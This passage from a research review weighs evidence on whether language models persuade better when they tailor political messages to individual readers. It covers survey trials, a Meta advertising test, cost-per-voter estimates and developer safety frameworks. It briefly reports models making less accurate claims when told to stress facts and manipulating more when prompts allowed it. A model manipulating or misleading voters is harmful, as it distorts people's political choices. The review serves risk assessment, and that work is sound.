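Models also make simulated people's opinions too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with a 2024 US survey covering 52 attitudes and found that simulated people's opinions were much more tightly connected than real people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for 14,000 simulated Europeans, each based on a real survey respondent. The simulated answers to 15 questions varied along about five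 effective dimensions, and the real answers along nearly ten. A conservative with some unusual views may therefore get a message that suits a more typical conservative.

Part of the problem is how researchers prompt the model. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had GPT-4o mini answer 84 policy questions as a member of each of 20 groups, repeating each question 20 times. They also asked it directly what share of the group would choose each answer. The role-played members of a group agreed with each other far too often. The direct estimates reflected more of the group's disagreement and were closer to the real survey in 77 per cent of comparisons. Hackenburg and Margetts' prompt described a single "person X", which may likewise have led GPT-4 to write for a typical member of the group.

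#### Predicting what will persuade someone

Even perfectly predicting someone's opinions wouldn't reveal which argument would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about simulated survey respondents.

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, tested something closer to tailoring. They gave GPT-4 a debate from an online forum and a voter's characteristics, and asked whether the voter would agree with one side, agree with the other, or call it a tie after reading the debate. GPT-4 was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for crowdworkers and 33 per cent for random guessing. Even this may overstate its ability to match arguments to people, since many voters probably agreed afterwards with the side they already favoured.

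GPT-4 did better when Rescala and colleagues asked which side had argued more convincingly overall. It agreed with the majority of voters in 60.5 per cent of debates, about as often as an individual voter did. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable, because a majority verdict is easier to predict than one person's opinion.

Larger studies also suggest that models are better at predicting what works on average than what works for particular readers. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and others tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but overestimated their size. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of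 another. Tailoring depends on interactions between the message and the reader. Interactions are often hard to replicate with human participants too, so GPT-4 doesn't account for the whole gap.

Together, these results suggest that GPT-4 can write a strong generic message and has trouble using a profile to improve on it. In the British chatbot experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points even though participants had explained their views in their own words, so poor guesses about the reader can't fully explain the small gain.

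If misjudgement is the main problem, tailoring should work best for the groups whose opinions a model predicts most accurately. Hackenburg and Margetts recommend studying that relationship. A more direct test would give the model pretest results showing which arguments had worked on similar people. Tappin and colleagues' software had such results when it chose videos.

### Arguments that work on nearly everyone

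A profile is of little use if the best argument for one voter is also the best for most others. The main evidence from language models concerns checkable factual claims, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* counted in about 91,000 conversations. Each chatbot followed one of eight persuasion strategies, and the strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, one or two extra claims would match the entire benefit of personal information.

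Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. It also reduced the share of accurate claims to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent with other instructions. False claims did not seem to be especially persuasive, though. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

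The figure of 0.30 points per claim is correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims. A chatbot that concentrates on facts may also write longer replies or sound more confident. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99), with only eight strategies to compare at a time.

Another result from the same study suggests that the number of claims only partly explains how persuasive a model is. Adding a reward model to open models increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would make the models about 0.35 points more persuasive, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a better choice of claims. Across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims explained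 an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that conversations in which the chatbot named sources or gave evidence and numbers changed attitudes no more than others (estimate 0.007, interval −0.013 to 0.026). Conversations with tailored messages changed attitudes slightly more (0.082, interval 0.041 to 0.124), although the estimate for calls to action was more than four times as large. These are also correlations. People who reveal a lot about themselves make tailoring easier and may also be easier to persuade.

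In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, telling the chatbots to avoid facts removed more than three quarters of their effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, though it comes from one election.

None of these studies shows that the same facts persuade everyone. One voter may respond to the cost of a policy and another to its effect on crime, and the average effect of each claim would hide that difference. Coppock's evidence of parallel responses suggests that such differences are usually small, though Tappin and colleagues' immigration videos are an exception.

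To find out why accurate profiles added so little, researchers could show randomly chosen arguments to a large sample and rank the arguments by their effect in each group. If the same argument came first in every group, no model could use those groups' profiles to pick a better one. If the rankings differed but the model's tailored messages still had no advantage, the model would be picking the wrong arguments.

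### What tailoring costs

If the same arguments worked best on everyone, or if GPT-4 had hardly changed its messages, tailored and generic messages should have been about equally persuasive. But on China, the instruction to tailor seems to have made the messages worse, even though the profiles were accurate.

Falsely tailored messages did even worse, with about half the average effect of generic ones. Some of that loss comes from addressing the wrong kind of person. But accurately tailored messages about China also did worse than generic ones, which suggests that part of the loss comes from tailoring itself.

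GPT-4 may have dropped a better general argument to make room for one that seemed to suit the reader. The messages were all about 200 words long, so anything it added had to replace something else. If the figure of 0.30 points per claim also applied to written messages, which is uncertain, leaving out two claims would reduce the effect by 0.6 points, more than personal information added in the British conversations. GPT-4's smartwatch advertisement in Xu and colleagues' study had this problem.

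Researchers could start by counting the claims in the tailored and generic messages on China, which would take little effort. A new trial could then have the model keep all the arguments and facts of a generic message and adapt only their order, examples and tone. If the deficit disappeared, missing arguments would probably be the cause, but if it remained, the adapted tone might be putting readers off.

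Readers may also react badly when they notice something odd, but the 3-point rise in suspicion of AI authorship was too small to explain much of the deficit. The suspicion may even have done no harm, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's trust in language models made no detectable difference to how far a model moved their opinions.

Suspicion of being profiled might matter more. Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that people think less of a message once they realise it targets them. Their trial asked readers to say who had written the message, but not whether they thought it used their personal data.

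### What better models and data could change

Stronger models could plausibly fix weak tailoring and poor guesses about readers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on data from past experiments. Its predictions matched the distribution of people's responses about 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's did. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that general models such as GPT-4o were less accurate for people over 75, rural residents and people on low incomes, and that training on survey data narrowed those gaps.

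Some gaps in accuracy may be harder to close. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models on individual people's known opinions and still found lower accuracy for centrist and right-wing people and for neutral answers. This is a problem for campaigns, which often want to persuade centrists.

Richer data would help only if it improved the choice of argument. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to infer whether Reddit users were Democrats or Republicans from their posts on other subjects. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. A campaign could use this method to fill gaps in its voter file. But Argyle and colleagues' tailored messages had no clear advantage even though GPT-4 had every reader's party affiliation.

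More facts can also be redundant. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues had nine small open models predict people's positions in online debates. On a similar measure, scored out of 100, the models averaged 50.5 with no information, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with people's earlier positions and 57.8 with both. On some subjects, adding the second kind of information made the predictions worse. Larger models might combine the two better. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might still make tailoring work, though nobody has identified one.

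A better model could also avoid making messages less persuasive by tailoring them, if it recognised when a general argument was stronger and used it unchanged. Tailored messages would then be as persuasive as generic ones, but not more so. They can be more persuasive only if different arguments work best on different readers. A stronger model might find new arguments that appeal to only some voters, so tests of existing messages can't establish how large those differences could become. But if the differences remain small, even a model that could predict exactly what would persuade each voter would send most of them the same message.

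## From survey screens to live campaigns and risk assessments

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to read one message or hold one conversation, then asked for their opinion within minutes. Campaigns can't count on that much attention. Voters scroll past campaign messages, see rival ones, and may hear from a campaign many times or never. A platform also decides who sees an advertisement, and campaigns want votes rather than survey answers.

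*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Survey trials measure only the second step, so they would miss any benefit of tailoring that comes from catching people's attention.

Tailoring could be useful for getting more people to talk to a chatbot. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 8,253 people on Meta's platforms saw an offer of $1 for talking to a chatbot, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) sent it at least two messages. If a tailored invitation raised that share to 1.0 per cent, it would produce about 11 per cent more conversations. In the British chatbot conversations, personal information added only about 5 per cent to the effect.

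Repeated contact is harder to study. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, which a study of a single conversation can't test. But a profile may be less necessary if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

### A live test on Meta's platforms

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested whether tailored advertisements attract more attention from people who haven't agreed to read them. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write advertisements for 20 articles in the Guardian. None of the articles was political, and every advertisement that ran promoted the same one, about a hiking trail in Corsica.

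The models tailored the text to women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults aged 55 and over, in three ways:

- Language: they changed the tone or addressed the group directly.
- Themes: they added ideas associated with the group that were not in the article.
- Details: they picked out parts of the article likely to interest the group.

GPT-4o scored the drafts, and the researchers ran the highest-scoring one of each kind in the United Kingdom. Each group's campaign also included a generic advertisement and one with only the picture. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each version.

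| Audience | Picture only | Generic | Language | Themes | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant gain in engagement from any of the three strategies. However, their regression compares each version with the picture alone, and its main coefficients strictly describe only young men. The table allows a more direct comparison. Averaged over the four groups, about 22.1 per cent of people interacted with the tailored advertisements and 20.5 per cent with the generic ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3 to +3.4). The result is therefore compatible with no gain, but also with a gain large enough to be useful to an advertiser.

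The clearest sign of harm came from the language version for older adults, which did about as badly as the picture alone and worse than the generic text. It opened with "Fellow adventurers (55+)", the kind of open appeal that Hackenburg and Margetts had forbidden. But this was only one advertisement, and GPT-4o had scored it lowest of those selected, so the text may just have been weak.

Meta's testing tool divides the audience between the versions, but within each part Meta's software still shows the advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, so the test isn't a true randomised experiment. A version with high engagement may have been more appealing, or the software may have shown it to more receptive people. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore treat their results as a measure of how advertisements perform under real conditions, rather than of their effect on a given person.

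An advertiser may not care which of the two it is paying for. In every group, the cheapest tailored version cost one to three cents less per interaction than the generic one, which cost 12 to 15 cents. But liking an advertisement for a hiking article is very different from changing a political opinion, so the test is better evidence about attention than about persuasion.

#### Preferences in a survey

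El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the four versions with text to 200 people from each group on Prolific. Men, women and young adults most often picked the generic version as the one they would engage with. But on Meta, the generic version had the lowest engagement of all five versions among women and young adults.

Older adults themselves preferred the version with added themes, but most often chose the language version as the one their peers would like. Their own preference better predicted the result of the live test. Survey participants compared four texts side by side, whereas Meta's users saw only one, so the two tests differed in format as well as realism.

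#### The platform's choice of audience

In a further experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues removed all targeting and let Meta's software determine which British users saw each advertisement. When the advertisement had only a picture, 62.7 per cent of the people reached were men. Adding text in language tailored to women lowered that to 54.4 per cent, while adding text in language tailored to men raised it to 64.2 per cent. The gap of nearly 10 points between the two versions with text must come from their wording or from chance variation in delivery.

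Choosing details for young adults raised their share of the audience from 40.9 to 49.1 per cent. Tailoring for older adults lowered their share, from 14.1 per cent with the picture alone to about 8 per cent with tailored language or themes. The version with tailored language reached more people in total than the picture alone, but it reached only about 390 older adults, compared with about 530 for the picture. To make up the difference, a text written for older adults would have to be roughly 36 per cent more effective on each one it reached.

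This experiment included no generic text for comparison, so part of the loss may come from adding any text. A campaign can also ask Meta to show an advertisement to older people, although Meta's automated system treats such requests as suggestions. Survey trials don't capture any of this, because the researchers deliver every tailored message to its intended recipient.

### Appeals that compete for the same money

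The charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour through donations. The appeals also competed with each other, because donations to all six on a page came from the same small bonus. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, but falsely tailored appeals raised less than accurately tailored ones in both.

Because the bonus was fixed, a cent given to one charity couldn't go to another. Among people who gave anything in the second experiment, tailored appeals received a 7.2 percentage point larger share of donations than generic ones. This shows that tailoring can help a message compete with others, which is relevant to elections because candidates compete for the same votes. It doesn't show that tailoring makes people give more overall, since every participant saw all three kinds of appeal.

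The stakes were also tiny. Tailoring gained about a quarter of a cent per appeal, and the money came from the researchers.

Using GPT-4.5 instead of a human writer made about as much difference as tailoring the appeals. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5's appeals raised 14.2 per cent of the bonus each, compared with 12.7 per cent for appeals by people trained in behavioural science. In the second, they raised 13.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for appeals by paid amateurs.

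### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary advertising, starting with surveys. In an experiment with 5,198 Americans, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

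Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of reaching people. Political practitioners put the price of video advertising on YouTube at about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election. Finding someone willing to talk to a chatbot cost $2.39 on Prolific and between $2.64 and $3.68 through advertisements on Meta, including the cost of running the model. From these figures, they calculated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements.

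That comparison depends almost entirely on how much of each survey effect persists outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share for the video advertisements. The median estimate was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, in their calculation. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect persists. The table applies the same assumption to both the advertisements and the chatbots.

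| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so chatbots may well keep more of their effect outside surveys. But even if chatbots keep all of their effect, advertisements cost less than every estimate for chatbots once they keep just over 2 per cent of their own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect outside surveys.

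Scale is also a problem for chatbots. The researchers estimate that chatbot conversations with every active American user of Prolific would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would win about 21,000, even under the harsh 1 per cent assumption. Showing the paid invitation to half of American adults on Meta might win 57,000, if they responded as often as people in the small test did.

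At these prices, if a profile is worth at most about 5 per cent of the cost of a conversation, a campaign should pay no more than about 11 to 17 cents for each person's data.

#### Newer models against advertisements

Three of the same researchers repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of 19,145 participants. In August 2025, conversations with four models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign advertisement. Conversations about the minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. The researchers had no working advertisement for that issue, so they estimated an advertisement's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of their earlier study to the new sample.

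Better models are one likely reason for the change. But the newer chatbots also wrote at least twice as much per conversation, and their prompts simply told them to persuade or to rely on information, whereas the earlier prompt told Claude to listen, build rapport and use simple language.

An effect 50 per cent larger would cut the cost per persuaded voter to between $32 and $49, if it lasted as well as the earlier one. That is still far more than the $7 for advertisements under the median expert's assumption. None of the models' gains can be attributed to tailoring with a profile, because the study didn't compare chatbots that had a profile with chatbots that didn't.

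### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before release. Persuasion's place in these frameworks has been unsettled. According to Chen and colleagues, the system card, or report, that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024 classed political persuasion as a "medium" risk. The report relied mainly on ratings of how persuasive the model's messages seemed, which can differ from their effect on attitudes.

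In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not argue that models persuade badly or that tailoring fails. To handle the risk, OpenAI planned to restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and to investigate misuse.

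The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for dangers that need more study before it can set thresholds. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and called AI's persuasive capabilities in politics "still a contested issue".

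Other frameworks moved the opposite way. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes it among its capability thresholds. In the European Union, a code of practice sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers following the code must always assess. Following the code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but providers must still meet their duties under the Act.

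OpenAI brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet such laws. The framework defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes election interference. It describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons, but none for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing models beforehand.

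That argument has some merit, because a test before release can measure how much a message changes a reader's opinion but not how many readers a campaign will reach, and that number determines much of the cost in Chen and colleagues' estimates. However, a developer can't monitor what people do with a model they run on their own computers, and monitoring can't measure changes of opinion without asking voters.

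#### Tests that measure different things

Researchers who test models for manipulation often measure something other than the advantage of tailoring. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It measures a model's attempts to manipulate separately from their effect on people, and finds that more attempts don't always produce a larger effect, so counting personalised phrases in a transcript would be a poor substitute for measuring attitudes.

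*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests ten newly released models partly by having them try to change other models' opinions and votes. Such tests are easy to repeat for every release, but a model that is easily persuaded may be a poor substitute for a voter. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on different tasks, and that the highest rates of manipulation occurred only when prompts explicitly permitted it. Developers that each ran a different one of these tests could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model.

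### What null results imply for other models

In Hackenburg and Margetts' trial, generic messages written by a language model moved opinion by about 6 percentage points, so risk assessors would be wrong to conclude from the tailoring trials that language models aren't persuasive. A propagandist could send such messages to everyone, and restricting access to voter files wouldn't prevent it.

Results from one prompt on an old model also may not apply to later systems. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports a November 2025 test of four models with two prompts, one that only asked the model to persuade and one that told it to rely on information. The table shows how far each model moved opinion, in percentage points.

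| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. The exact ranking is uncertain, but in August the information prompt also lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The British researchers had found that prompt to be the best of eight with their models. If a prompt that helps one model can hurt another this much, a tailoring prompt that failed with GPT-4 might work with a newer model, or reduce its persuasiveness even more.

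OpenAI makes a similar allowance in both of its frameworks, treating a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a sensible precaution for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Taken too far, though, it would make every prediction about tailoring impossible to disprove, because someone could always blame a null result on the prompt.

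A null result is evidence against predictions of a large effect. Suppose one person predicted that tailoring would add 4 percentage points to the effect of GPT-4's messages, and another predicted that it would add nothing. Given the published estimate of −1.37 points and its standard error of 1.13, the observed result was about 38,000 times as likely under the second prediction. Treating the four issues as a small sample of political issues in general lowers that ratio to about 20, which is still strong evidence. But if the first person had predicted an advantage of 0.43 points, the ratio would be less than 2 by either method, and the trial would barely distinguish between the two predictions.

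How well these findings apply to a newer model depends on what has changed. The British experiments included models much stronger than GPT-4 and still found no large advantage from tailoring. Anyone who expects a large advantage from the next model should be able to say what those experiments lacked.

A developer could check at modest cost whether a new model makes tailoring much more powerful than it was in earlier trials. It could add generic and tailored messages, with several prompts for each, to the persuasion tests it already runs. About 900 people per group, asked for their attitudes before and after, would be enough to detect an increase that large.
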